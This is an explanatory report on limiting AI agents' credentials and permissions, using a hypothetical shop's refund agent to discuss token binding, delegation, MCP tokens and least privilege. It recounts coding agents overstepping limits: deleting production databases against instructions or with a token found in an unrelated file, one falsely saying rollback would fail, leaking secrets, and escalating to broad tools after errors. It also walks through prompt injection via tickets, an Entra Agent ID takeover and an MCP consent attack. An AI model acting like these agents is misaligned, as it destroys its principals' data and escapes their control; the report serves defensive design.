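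Many companies place a load balancer, a machine that spreads traffic across several servers, in front of their APIs. The encrypted connection often ends at the load balancer, which passes the certificate's details to the API in a header. In that setup, mutual TLS protects the API only if the load balancer removes any copy of that header added by a caller. Certificates also expire, and tokens tied to an old certificate don't work with its replacement, so the harness has to request new tokens when it gets a new certificate.

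Either method fails if the thief takes the private key along with the token, which is likely if both are in files on the same server. A security chip can hold the key so that no program can copy it. An intruder who controls the server could still use the chip to sign requests, but only while he has access to the server. Both methods also work only if the API supports them. The shop's payment provider issues an ordinary API key, so the shop can't use either method with that provider.

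Neither method restrains the agent, because the proof only establishes which program made the call, and the harness is the token's rightful holder. When the model requests a refund for a kettle that never broke, the harness signs a correct proof and the API accepts it. The same happens if a stranger's ticket persuaded the model to make the request. Binding would, however, have helped the café whose key ended up in a ticket, because the shop's agent could not have used a sender-constrained token from the error report without the café's private key.

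### Identity without a stored secret

Someone can still copy a private key stored in a file. Workload identity avoids the file because the platform that runs a program confirms the program's identity. Biometric Update reports that the US standards agency NIST recommends credentials of this general kind for agents, issued as needed, restricted to the intended recipient and valid only for the required period.

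SPIFFE is an open standard for giving programs such identities. In a typical installation, each server runs a helper program. The helper first proves which machine it is on, for example with a statement signed by the cloud platform. When the harness asks for an identity, the helper checks facts the operating system can confirm, such as the user account the process runs under. If they match an entry the shop's administrator has registered, the helper gives the harness a short-lived certificate with a name such as `spiffe://shop.example/refund-agent`. The helper replaces the certificate before it expires. The harness can use the certificate for mutual TLS and never has to store a password.

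Cloud federation extends this to services that another company runs. If the order system supported it, the shop could delete the key file that its order look-up now uses:

1. The cloud platform gives the harness a signed statement that names the program and the order system it is for.
2. The harness sends the statement to the order system's authorization server.
3. That server checks the signature, the intended recipient and the program's name against a rule the shop has set.
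4. It returns an access token that expires after a few minutes.

Microsoft's similar service within its own cloud is called managed identities. Infobae reports that Microsoft recommends it over stored secrets wherever an application can use it. The service would remove client secrets like the one leaked in the five-minute case.

The platform confirms a program's identity but can't tell whether all the code inside it is trustworthy. Microsoft (2026) analysed malicious packages with names imitating those of real packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript components. Once a developer had installed one, it requested credentials from Amazon's local credential services, much as a legitimate program would, so it didn't need a stored secret. A vague rule at the third step can also give programs access they shouldn't have. If the order system accepts any program in the shop's cloud account, the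 server that runs the shop's newsletter can read customers' orders.

When an agent runs commands, they usually run on the same machine as the harness, often under the same user account, so the helper may give them the harness's identity. To prevent this, the shop would need to run the commands under a separate account or on a separate machine.

### Address restrictions

Some APIs let a key's owner list the network addresses where the key can be used. The shop's harness runs on one server, so the payment provider could refuse the key from everywhere else. This is the easiest defence to add for an ordinary API key, since the harness needs no new code. The FBI similarly recommends restricting the interfaces companies use to manage their cloud accounts to trusted networks.

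An address restriction doesn't stop a thief who is already inside the permitted network. In the campaign that took under six hours, the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud and ran the agents from there, so the requests came from legitimate addresses. The shop would also need an address of its own, because if its cloud provider sends many customers' traffic through one shared address, the thief can rent a server there too. It would have to update the list of allowed addresses whenever it moved the harness, or refunds would stop. A developer's coding agent may run on a laptop at home in the morning and on a train in the afternoon, so a company usually has to route the agent's traffic through its own network before it can restrict the agent's addresses.

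The restriction does nothing about the shop's own agent, whose calls come from the permitted address.

### Keeping the secret away from the model

A coding agent often needs credentials, and the simplest way to supply them is to tell it which file to open. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a 2026 case in which a quality-assurance engineer told a coding assistant to examine proposed changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a configuration file for a GitLab access token, but the file also contained production passwords, a token for the company's human-resources system and credentials for a business-intelligence service.

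The assistant read the whole file in ten separate sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an outside AI service. When it later worked on a fresh copy of the project without the file, it listed all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. In one session it acknowledged that it had leaked secrets and advised replacing them. The account comes from NordLayer, a security company whose monitoring product found the case. TechRadar doesn't report that anyone misused the credentials. The assistant needed only one of the secrets, and it didn't need to see even that one, because a program outside the model could have attached the token.

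The shop's harness already does this for refunds, but an agent that can run any command needs a credential proxy, a separate program between the agent and the APIs. *AWS Security Digest #260* describes one for Amazon's cloud. The agent gets fake access keys and signs its requests with them as usual. The proxy validates each request, signs it again with the real credentials, and logs which action the request would perform. If the agent pastes its keys into a public comment, they won't work on Amazon's APIs because Amazon never issued them. The digest also describes a credential broker that keeps short-lived credentials in memory instead of in environment variables or files. This leaves fewer copies to steal, though a program that receives a real credential from the broker can still leak it.

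The proxy has to run where the agent can't read its memory or files, so a second program under the same user account on the same laptop may not be enough. The proxy must also send each secret only to the service it belongs to. If the agent could choose any destination, text written by a stranger could lead it to send a request to the stranger's server, and the proxy would attach the real key. The proxy also has to check who is calling, because otherwise any program that can reach it can make requests with the shop's keys without stealing them.

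A proxy also can't hide secrets that arrive in an API's response. If the agent is allowed to call an API that creates keys, the response will contain a working key. And hiding a key from the agent doesn't limit what the agent can do with it.

An employee can undo the arrangement by creating another key. In a second NordLayer case, a company's MCP connection appeared to block an assistant from its internal documentation. The employee asked whether a new API token would get around the block, and the assistant confirmed that it did.

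## Agent identities and delegated authority

A credential proxy hides the order system's key from the agent, but the order system must still determine whose permissions apply to each call, which depends on whose identity the credential carries. The shop can connect its agent through an employee's login, a service account that several programs share, or the agent's own identity, to which an employee delegates authority.

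### Three ways to connect the agent

Dana works on the shop's support desk. Each morning she starts the agent on the night's tickets and handles the ones it can't settle. The quickest way to connect the agent to the order system is to give the harness her password. The agent can then do everything Dana can, including changing delivery addresses and downloading customer lists. If 300 addresses change at eleven at night, the order system's records will show Dana's name whether she, the agent or a thief changed them. A thief who gets the password gets all her access and may be able to lock her out by changing it. The shop also can't revoke the agent's access without revoking Dana's.

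A shared service account needs the combined permissions of every program that uses it. If the refund agent shares an account with an accounting script that exports all orders and a warehouse program that marks them as shipped, the agent can do both, and so can anyone who steals the key. The order system can't identify which program made a call or who started it. Cancelling a stolen key stops all three programs from working unless the shop has already given them a new one. Microsoft warns that secrets shared across agents make revocation slow and incomplete.

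The shared account can also give employees more access than their jobs allow. Suppose a trainee isn't allowed to open wholesale customers' orders. She asks the agent to look one up, and the order system allows the request because it checks only the service account's permissions. The agent has become a confused deputy, even though nobody stole a key or planted any text.

With its own identity, the agent can work for Dana without pretending to be her. A well-configured order system then allows a call only if both Dana and the agent may make it. The agent can't change addresses for Dana, even though she may change them herself, because it lacks that permission. When it works for the trainee, it can't open wholesale orders. The records can show both names, though not which ticket led to the call. A thief who copies the agent's token gets only the permissions Dana and the agent share, and only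 until the token expires. The shop can disable the agent while Dana keeps working.

If the agent answers tickets at 3 a.m. under its own account, no employee is delegating authority to it, so no employee's permissions limit what it can do. The shop might therefore let it look up orders at night but leave refunds until morning.

Microsoft says teams often don't decide whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's authority or a mixture. The shop's agent currently uses a mixture. When it handles the cracked kettle, it reads the ticket with access the support manager approved, looks up the order as a service account and pays with a key that identifies only the shop.

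### Token exchange

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, distinguish impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the API can't tell the agent from Dana. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the API knows that it represents her. Their protocol, RFC 8693, dates from 2020 and can produce tokens of either kind. If the order system supported it, the exchange would work as follows:

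1. Dana signs in, and the harness receives a token that identifies her, called the subject token.
2. The harness obtains a second token that identifies the agent, called the actor token. It can use its workload identity to get one without a stored password.
3. The harness sends both tokens to the authorization server and asks for a token that can read orders in the order system.
4. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Dana. Her token can include that permission in a field called `may_act`.
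5. The server returns a new token, which the harness sends to the order system with each request.

The new token might contain these fields:

```
{"iss": "https://login.shop.example",
 "sub": "dana@shop.example",
 "act": {"sub": "refund-agent"},
 "aud": "https://orders.shop.example",
 "scope": "orders:read",
 "exp": 1796119800}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the server that made the token. The subject (`sub`) is the person whose authority the call uses, and the actor (`act`) is the program using that authority. The audience (`aud`) is the service that should accept the token, and the scope lists what the token permits. The expiry (`exp`) is in seconds since the start of 1970, and here it is 10:10 a.m. on 1 December 2026. The server signs the token, so the harness can't change any of these fields.

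If the harness had sent only Dana's token, the result could only have been impersonation, with no `act` field. Even sending both tokens doesn't guarantee delegation, because the authorization server may omit the actor from the token it issues. The shop would have to inspect a real token to see whether it contains an `act` field.

The harness should also request access to one service at a time, because a request that lists several scopes and several services covers every scope at every service. Suppose the harness needs to read orders and write replies to customers. If it requests a single token with "read" and "write" for both the order system and the helpdesk, it also requests permission to change orders.

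The authorization server needs to check which program is requesting a token. Jones and colleagues let each organisation decide whether to require this check, but they warn that without it, anyone who steals a token can trade it for others. A thief with Dana's token, for example, could collect a separate token for each service she uses.

After the exchange, the old and new tokens are independent, so cancelling Dana's token may leave the agent's token working until it expires. The protocol has no general way to pass on the cancellation. One example in the standard uses a token that lasts a minute, but an agent that must keep working after Dana goes home can also receive a refresh token.

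### Handing work to other agents

Suppose the shop's refund agent now passes questions about orders to a look-up agent and approved refunds to a payout agent. If it gives both of them its full authority, a stranger whose text steers the look-up agent can cause a refund. If the look-up agent's token only lets it read orders, it could still reveal customers' details, but it couldn't pay anyone.

Surapani and colleagues describe what happens when an agent delegates a task without narrowing the authority that goes with it. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent but omits the read-only restriction. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so it makes the payment. The payment service can confirm who called, but it can't tell that the user asked only for a summary.

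Agents can easily drop restrictions when they describe work to each other. A coordinating agent might turn "summarise these invoices, but don't pay any" into "deal with these invoices". If the restriction is also in the token, it still applies when an agent leaves it out of the instructions.

The refund agent can use token exchange to obtain a smaller token for the look-up agent. The actor field would then contain a short history:

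```
"act": {"sub": "lookup-agent",
        "act": {"sub": "refund-agent"}}
```

The outer actor is the program making the call, and the inner actor is the program that gave it the work. Under RFC 8693, the order system may base its decision on the look-up agent and the token's main fields, but not on the earlier actor, which is included only as information that can help an investigator. The standard doesn't require each new token to permit less than the last, so the shop has to set that rule in its authorization server.

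A token called a macaroon lets its holder add restrictions without contacting the server. The refund agent could add "read orders only" and "expires in two minutes" to a copy of its own macaroon and give that copy to the look-up agent. Each addition changes the signature in a way that the recipient can't reverse, so the look-up agent can't remove the restrictions. However, the order system must support them, and few services are likely to support restrictions that one shop invented.

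Surapani and colleagues describe several newer designs that apply this idea to agents, but caution that the agreement among these designs comes from a few early sources. The case for shrinking authority follows from least privilege even without those designs, since a sub-agent with a smaller job needs fewer permissions.

### One token for each MCP server

The Model Context Protocol uses the audience field to stop one server from using a token at another. The client must include the MCP server's address in the `resource` parameter of both its approval request and its token request. The authorization server can then issue a token for that address only.

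Suppose the helpdesk and a sales-reporting service both trust the shop's authorization server. An intruder who controls the reporting server takes a token the agent sent there and tries it on the helpdesk. The helpdesk must refuse the token because its audience field contains the reporting server's address. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, notes that since June 2025 clients have had to name the intended server in a parameter when they request a token, but that many clients still omit the parameter and many servers still skip the matching check.

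The protection also depends on the authorization server supporting the parameter. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to send it even though some authorization servers may not support it. These rules do not cover local servers, such as the shop's order look-up.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains why an MCP server must not pass the agent's token on to another API. If the API accepted that token, a client could call the API directly and avoid the MCP server's rate limits and checks. The API's records might attribute a call to the wrong program. Someone with a stolen token could also extract data through a server that forwards tokens without checking them.

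If the MCP server and the second API trust the same authorization server, token exchange can provide a separate token that still names Dana as the subject. If the MCP server uses its own shared service account instead, the call no longer identifies Dana and her permissions no longer limit it, even if earlier calls in the chain were carefully delegated.

The best-practices document also describes how an attacker can obtain a token without the user's approval. Some MCP servers connect to another company's API using one fixed client ID for all users. After a user approves the connection once, that company may leave a cookie in her browser and skip the approval page next time. An attacker registers his own client with the MCP server and sends the user a link. When she clicks it, the cookie counts as her approval and her browser delivers a code to the attacker, which he exchanges for a token.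 To prevent this, the MCP server must ask the user to approve each client separately. The July 2026 version of the protocol deprecated the automatic registration that the attack relies on, but some servers still offer it.

These rules limit where a stolen token works, but not what the agent does at the right server.

### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Entra Agent ID, part of Microsoft's identity service, gives each agent its own name and permissions. A developer creates a blueprint, and a company can create many agents from it. Each agent signs in through the blueprint, which exchanges its own token for one belonging to that agent.

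Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) describes a staged attack on this arrangement. A parent company and its subsidiary each have a tenant, which is a separate directory of users and programs. The parent's tenant holds a blueprint for agents that help the personnel team. The subsidiary has used it to create one agent, which helps employees who have lost access to their accounts.

1. The attacker has taken over the account of an administrator who manages agents in the parent's tenant. He adds a new password to the blueprint.
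2. The parent has no agents made from this blueprint. A guest account reveals the subsidiary's web domain, and a public page gives him the identifier of its tenant.
3. He signs in to the subsidiary's tenant as the blueprint and finds the agent, which can issue temporary passes for any user's account.
4. He exchanges the blueprint's token for the agent's token and issues an eight-hour pass for an account called "globaladmin".
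5. He signs in with the pass, which bypasses both the password and the second login factor, and takes control of the subsidiary's tenant.

The subsidiary had never agreed to trust the parent's whole tenant. One administrator had consented to a single agent.

In its demonstration, Datadog chose conditions that favoured the attacker, who began with a powerful administrator's account and found an agent with a dangerous permission. The demonstration therefore can't show how common such attacks are. Datadog also sells software that detects them. Datadog Security Labs says third-party applications in Entra already carry the same basic risk, but one blueprint can be linked to many identities, so a single stolen credential may give an attacker wider access.

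Microsoft's general guidance is to give each agent a dedicated identity, "not a shared secret or reused service account". Entra Agent ID gives agents separate names and permissions, but it follows the advice against shared secrets less closely, because anyone with a credential on a blueprint can sign in as any agent created from it. If the shop created its three agents from one blueprint, a thief who stole such a credential from the look-up agent's server could also use the payout agent's permissions.

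Microsoft blocks certain API permissions for agents, according to Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026). But the tester found no similar restriction on roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, where an agent can hold the powerful Owner role. The identity-security company Semperis warns that administrators may also underestimate an agent's access, because audit tools can miss permissions the agent inherits from its blueprint.

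Stronger credentials would solve only part of the problem. Datadog's *Azure agent identity authenticated with a client secret*, a rule for detecting suspicious sign-ins, is based on agents normally using certificates or federated credentials. These are harder to steal than passwords, but the attacker in the demonstration added his own credential to the blueprint instead of stealing the existing one. Datadog Security Labs therefore recommends restricting who can take over a blueprint and reviewing the permissions of agents made from other organisations' blueprints.

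Agents themselves can also add the credential. The security company Red Canary gives an example alert about an agent that did so using a permission someone had assigned it earlier. Red Canary says this breaks the intended security model. An agent with that permission could give itself access to every other agent made from the blueprint.

### Adopted standards and drafts

Many of the rules for delegated authority come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Anyone can submit a draft. A working group may adopt and revise it, and the IETF may eventually publish it as a standard. A draft expires after six months unless someone renews it.

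By late 2026, there were finished standards for identifying a user, naming an actor and restricting a token to one service, but standards for how different companies should describe agents were still drafts.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693) | Exchanging tokens and naming the subject and actor | Published IETF standard |
| Resource indicators (RFC 8707) | Requesting a token for a particular service | Published IETF standard |
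| OpenID Connect | Proving which user signed in | Published OpenID Foundation standard |
| MCP authorization | Connecting agents to remote MCP servers | Published specification, optional to implement |
| Identity assertion grant (ID-JAG) | Letting an employer approve an agent's access to a service | IETF working-group draft |
| OAuth actor profile | Describing agents consistently in tokens | Individual's draft |
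| AI Agent Authentication and Authorization | Treating agents as programs with delegated authority | Draft |

RFC 8693 defines the actor field, but in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that no specification yet gives a consistent way to use it across different kinds of token. There is also no standard way to state whether the actor is an AI agent or another program. Two companies could both follow RFC 8693 and still fail to understand each other's tokens. McGuinness proposes a common format, but the first version of his draft expired on 1 November 2026.

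Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an extension that lets a company's IT team decide centrally which MCP servers employees can connect to. The company's login service issues a short-lived signed statement that a particular employee may let a particular agent access one server with certain scopes. That server's authorization server exchanges the statement for an access token. WorkOS points out that the extension is marked stable even though the statement's format is an IETF draft, which had last been revised in May 2026 when WorkOS wrote about it. Developers who adopt the extension may have to change their code if the draft changes.

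NIST's advice to use short-lived credentials restricted to one recipient fits the same approach, but it doesn't specify how a token should describe an agent. OpenID Connect, the OpenID Foundation's finished standard, can prove that Dana signed in, but not that she authorized the agent to refund order 4417.

The shop could therefore use delegation today between systems it controls. The payment provider accepts only an API key, so the shop would have to wait for the provider to support something better.

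### The limits of a verified identity

None of these mechanisms checks whether an action is right. A token that correctly names Dana and the agent is still valid when the agent refunds an intact kettle, as are the signed proofs of a sender-constrained token. Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that a well-identified agent can still misuse valid authority.

They still regard identity as a foundation for the other defences, because without it nobody can tell whose authority a call uses. Suppose Dana may refund up to $500 and the shop wants to limit the agent to $100. The payment service can't apply the lower limit if the agent's calls arrive under Dana's name. It also can't suspend the agent for making mistakes without suspending Dana too.

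A separate identity does let the shop give the agent less authority than Dana has, which reduces the harm from theft, steering and the agent's own mistakes. But a permission to issue refunds of up to $100 allows the agent to refund any intact kettle the shop has sold for less than that, as well as the cracked one in order 4417.

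## Limiting an agent to what its task needs

In two well-documented cases, a coding agent used access its task didn't require to delete a company's live data. No attacker was involved, and both agents had been given written instructions that should have prevented the deletion.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to SaaStr, the agent had access to the production database, which held live business data, during development. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated his instructions many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters. When the agent's queries returned nothing, it ran destructive commands.

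Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post reprinted by NDTV and wrote that it "should never be possible". The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025).

A narrower credential would not have solved Lemkin's problem, because his development version and his live application shared one database. Any credential that let the agent build the application would also have let it damage live data. A read-only credential would have prevented the deletion, but it would also have prevented much of the building work. Replit responded by starting to separate development and production databases automatically, so an agent can now be given a credential that works only on the development database.

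PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, kept its data with the hosting company Railway. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a separate environment for testing. According to founder Crane's account from the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production database.

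Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He and Crane agree that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that nobody had asked it to delete anything, and that the API carried out its deletion request immediately. Only Crane reports that he had created the token just to add and remove web domains and that the deletion took nine seconds. He also quotes a confession that the agent wrote when he asked for an explanation. The confession is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation regardless of what happened.

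The accounts disagree about whether a narrower token existed. Crane writes that every Railway token has full power over the account. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and according to Railway's documentation, *Public API*, a project token is limited to a single environment. But in *Generating tokens for PR deployments*, a Railway employee told a customer that the company offered nothing more granular. Crane could apparently have limited his token to one environment, but not to one kind of action.

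A token limited to staging should not have worked on a production volume. But if Crane needed to change domains on the live service, he needed a production token, which could presumably have been used to delete production volumes too. Only a token limited to domain changes would have reliably stopped the agent.

Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware. Railway also changed its API so that deleted volumes stay recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through its website already did. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026) gives the PocketOS deletion as the reason.

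Lemkin's agent used access that he had given it but that its task didn't need, while Crane's agent used a key that nobody had given it.

### Roles made for people and scripts

A role is a bundle of permissions for a job. Dana's role at the shop covers everything she might have to do in a year, such as changing an address or downloading a customer list before a product recall. She rarely uses most of these permissions, and she knows when each is appropriate. Unlike a script, an agent might use permissions its task doesn't need.

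Excess permissions were common long before agents, since people rarely remove a permission that has never caused trouble. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's finding that accounts and programs in several clouds used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that judged 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows over-privileged.

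A token can give an agent far more access than its task needs. For example, a developer connects a coding assistant to GitHub with an older type of token that covers all her repositories. The assistant can now use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository she can open. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository.

A role's permissions can also grow without anyone planning it. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job only involves reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and gives it write access to everything it can read. Microsoft recommends building roles around small tasks, such as drafting a ticket, and using separate roles for gathering evidence and making changes.

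### Five levels of access

The shop can narrow its agent's access at five levels.

| Level | What the agent has now | What the kettle ticket needs |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | All three tools on every ticket | The refund tool only if the customer wants money back |
| Timing of calls | A refund at any point | A refund only after an order look-up |
| Arguments | Any order and any amount | Order 4417 and up to $38 |
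| Returned data | The customer's whole record | The item, price and delivery date |
| Sub-agents | Everything the main agent has | Reading order 4417 |

The shop needs a policy enforcement point, a component outside the model that allows or refuses each call. Writing the limits into the model's instructions isn't enough, because a model can ignore them, as Lemkin's agent ignored his eleven warnings.

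A model is less likely to request a tool that isn't visible to it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) treats the list of visible tools as temporary authority. In its example, an email agent that has to summarise a message doesn't need the tools that send, forward and delete email. If those tools are visible, only the model's judgement protects the mailbox from a malicious message.

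The Risk-Aware Causal Gating method requires a description of what must be true before each tool runs, what the tool produces and how risky it is. Before each step, a program outside the model works out which tools lead to the goal. It adds a penalty for risk, so at the default setting it avoids an irreversible tool unless the alternative would take at least eight more steps. It shows the model a risky tool only after a trusted source has supplied the required authorization, such as a user's confirmation of the recipient.

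Iyer and Suresh Babu tested the method on RiskGate, a benchmark they built, and repeated the test with seven commercially hosted models. The method eliminated the calls to high-risk tools that injected text had prompted, and tasks that needed authorization still finished. That result follows largely from the design, since the software refuses any call to a hidden tool. The protection collapsed when injected text could forge the authorization, which is the more informative result. In the shop, the sentence "refund approved by Dana" in a ticket must not count as Dana's approval.

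Hiding a tool doesn't keep an agent from an API it can reach another way. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's MCP server has a fixed set of tools, so an agent using it can't "go rogue". But a fixed set of MCP tools would not have stopped Crane's agent, which sent a web request with a token from a file.

Limits on arguments are more precise. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, define a permission as a resource and an action, and let each application arrange its resources in a tree. The shop could grant the agent this permission for the kettle ticket:

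```
Customer(8812)::Order(4417)    read
```

When the agent makes a call, AC4A intercepts it and the application works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A then subtracts the permissions the agent has and refuses the call if any are left over. For example, if the agent has permission for order 4417 but requests both 4417 and 4471, AC4A refuses the call because the permission for 4471 is left over. AC4A does the subtraction separately for each action, so permission to read an order never counts as permission to change it.

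Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A on a game of noughts and crosses and on a flight booking that involves a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. These case studies show that AC4A can express useful permissions, but not how well it would resist a determined attacker. AC4A also relies on each application to describe its resources correctly. If the order system treats a bulk export as reading one order, AC4A will let an agent with permission to read that order run the export.

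A tool that returns less data gives the agent less to leak. The order look-up could leave out the customer's phone number and address, which a refund doesn't require. Sharma and Grossman point out that leaks are still possible. An agent allowed to read only this week's calendar may learn about next week's meetings from an event marked "weekly".

The same limits should apply to a sub-agent. One that looks up the order needs only the item, price and delivery date, not the ticket, which may contain a stranger's instructions.

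### The refund policy in numbers

The shop can write its refund policy as rules that the harness checks before it uses the payment key:

```
allow issue_refund(order, amount) only if
    order.customer == ticket.customer
    order.delivered is within the last 30 days
    0 < amount <= min(100, order.paid - order.refunded)
    ticket.refunds == 0
    refunded_today + amount <= 800
otherwise refuse, and leave the ticket to Dana
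```

The values must come from the shop's systems, not from the model. For example, `ticket.customer` is the account that signed in to the helpdesk, whatever the name in the message. The harness must also add a refund to the daily total before it sends the request. Otherwise, if it processes two tickets at the same time, it could read a total of $750 for both and issue another $50 refund for each.

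Without the last line, the model might respond to a refused $140 refund by trying $100, and the customer would receive a partial refund that nobody had decided on.

The tool also has no argument for a card number, so the agent can only refund the card used for the original payment, even if someone convinces it to send the money to another card.

To calculate the largest possible loss, suppose the payment provider would still refund 6,000 of the shop's orders. Of these, 5,400 cost $100 or less and average $35. The other 600 cost more than $100 and average $135. A runaway agent making five refunds a minute could refund all 6,000 orders in 20 hours.

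| Rules in force | Calculation | Largest loss in a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,400 × $35 + 600 × $135 | $270,000 |
| $100 limit per refund | 5,400 × $35 + 600 × $100 | $249,000 |
| Also one refund per ticket, on the customer's own order | 200 × $100 | $20,000 |
| Also $800 daily total | $800 | $800 |

The $100 limit removes only 8% of the exposure because the shop mostly sells cheap things. Tying each refund to a ticket helps far more. It also catches a misread order number, unless the wrong order belongs to the same customer. The limit on the daily total is the firmest because an attacker can open extra tickets but can't raise that limit.

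None of the rules can establish whether the kettle is cracked, so a customer who lies about her own $38 order will still get a refund, as she might from Dana.

### Permissions derived from the task

The shop can write these rules by hand because its agent has three tools and one kind of job. A general assistant receives a different task each time, so researchers have built several systems to generate the rules automatically.

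PAuth derives them from the user's request. If the user asks an agent to pay €50 to a particular account, PAuth should allow that payment and block a payment of €500 or one to another account, whether the model made a mistake or followed an attacker's text. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), the paper that presents PAuth, found no existing test of this ability and introduced one called AuthBench. It takes tasks from AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks used to study prompt injection, and adds calls that depart from each task in a specific way. PAuth has to reject all of these calls. This is a harder test than replaying known attacks because it doesn't depend on whether a particular attack fools a particular model.

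The researchers also rewrote AgentDojo's task descriptions to make them more explicit. Real users often write requests like "pay the bill in my inbox", which leaves out the amount and the recipient, so PAuth may have to ask the user while the agent is working. PAuth alerts the user before it forbids a call, which reduces wrongful refusals but gives the user more decisions to make.

Progent starts with a policy and changes it during the task. According to Parkinson and colleagues, it can narrow the policy automatically but needs approval to expand it. Requiring approval only for expansion is sensible, because expanding the policy by mistake could lead to the loss of a database, whereas narrowing it by mistake only wastes some time. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) groups Progent with MiniScope, which also enforces least privilege on an agent's tool calls. AgenTRIM is related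 work on restricting tools.

The published results don't yet support ranking these systems, because they measure different things. RiskGate measures whether risky tools stay hidden, AuthBench measures whether the arguments match the task, and AC4A's case studies measure neither. A system could do well on RiskGate and still refund the wrong order, since Iyer and Suresh Babu say their method doesn't stop bad arguments to an authorized tool.

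### Agents that choose broader tools

If an agent reliably chose the narrowest tool that worked, extra permissions would matter less. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three narrow tools and three broad ones, and any of the six could complete the task alone. In one, an agent enrolling a student in a biology course could use the ordinary registration tools or an administrator's tool that ignores the enrolment rules.

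The first call to each narrow tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but the tool worked if the agent tried again. The broad tools worked immediately. An agent failed the test if it used a broad tool within five turns while it still had an untried narrow one.

Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, failed in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

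Errors made the stronger models more likely to choose broad tools. GPT-5.2 chose one at the outset in only five scenarios, but did so in 13 more after trying one narrow tool and in another 35 after trying two. Crane's agent behaved similarly when it looked for another credential after one didn't work. The shop's agent receives error messages all day, and a brief fault at the order system could make it try something broader.

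The test counts it as a failure when an agent tries two narrow tools and uses a broad one after both fail, though many engineers would do the same. Every narrow tool also failed on first use, which would be unusual in a working system. The percentages are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often a deployed agent will overreach.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its use of broad tools. Yang and colleagues applied one such training method to two small models. Ministral-8B's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its use of broad tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Qwen2.5-7B's harmful score also fell sharply, while its use of broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Enrolling a student is a harmless request, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't teach it to avoid using a broad tool for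 the task.

The researchers also told models to prefer tools with fewer privileges and to retry before using broader ones. This reduced the problem, but it helped less after narrow tools had failed.

Training aimed at the problem worked better. Models first learned from 1,994 examples of careful tool use, then were rewarded for finishing with narrow tools and penalised for using a broad one too soon. Qwen3-8B's failure rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and a reasoning version of the smaller Qwen3-4B reached 18.9%. The models kept at least 95.8% of their scores on general tests. However, each narrow tool failed once and then worked in both the training scenarios and the test, so the models may partly have learned to try each tool twice.

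Even the best trained model used a broad tool unnecessarily in almost one in five scenarios. The shop can avoid the problem by not giving its agent a broad tool.

### Wrongful refusals, rule-writing and vague requests

Every rule will sometimes block an honest request. Suppose a customer buys a kettle for her brother and he reports the crack. The order isn't in his account, so the harness refuses the refund. Or suppose a pallet falls off a lorry and 40 customers ask for $38 each on the same day. The $800 daily total covers 21 of them, and the other 19 have to wait for Dana. An attacker could also make honest customers wait by using up the daily total.

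Researchers should measure wrongful refusals as well as blocked attacks, because a system that blocks everything would otherwise get a perfect security score. Iyer and Suresh Babu count the steps at which the agent could see the tool it needed, and the tasks that failed because a necessary tool never appeared.

Someone also has to write and maintain the rules. AC4A needs a resource tree from every application and a function that compares permissions. For RiskGate, two people labelled each tool's risk and chose the higher label when they disagreed. That is manageable for a benchmark, but a company with hundreds of tools would have to repeat the work whenever a tool changed. Many people will instead give the agent a broad role and intend to narrow it later.

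Vague requests are harder, because even a careful rule-writer can't tell what the user wants. Sharma and Grossman give the example of a user who asks an agent to find room on her calendar for a meeting. The agent might look for a free hour, or make one by deleting other events. A system that derives permissions from her words has to decide whether "find room" includes deleting. Blocking deletion may prevent what she meant, but allowing it means she may lose an appointment. Starting with read access is safer, since she can always grant more.

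### Permitted calls that add up to harm

An agent can follow every rule and still cause serious harm over time. The daily total limits the shop's loss to $800 a day, but an agent that wastes the full amount every day costs the shop $292,000 in a year, more than it could originally have lost in one day. The shop also needs a monthly total or someone who would notice if refunds doubled.

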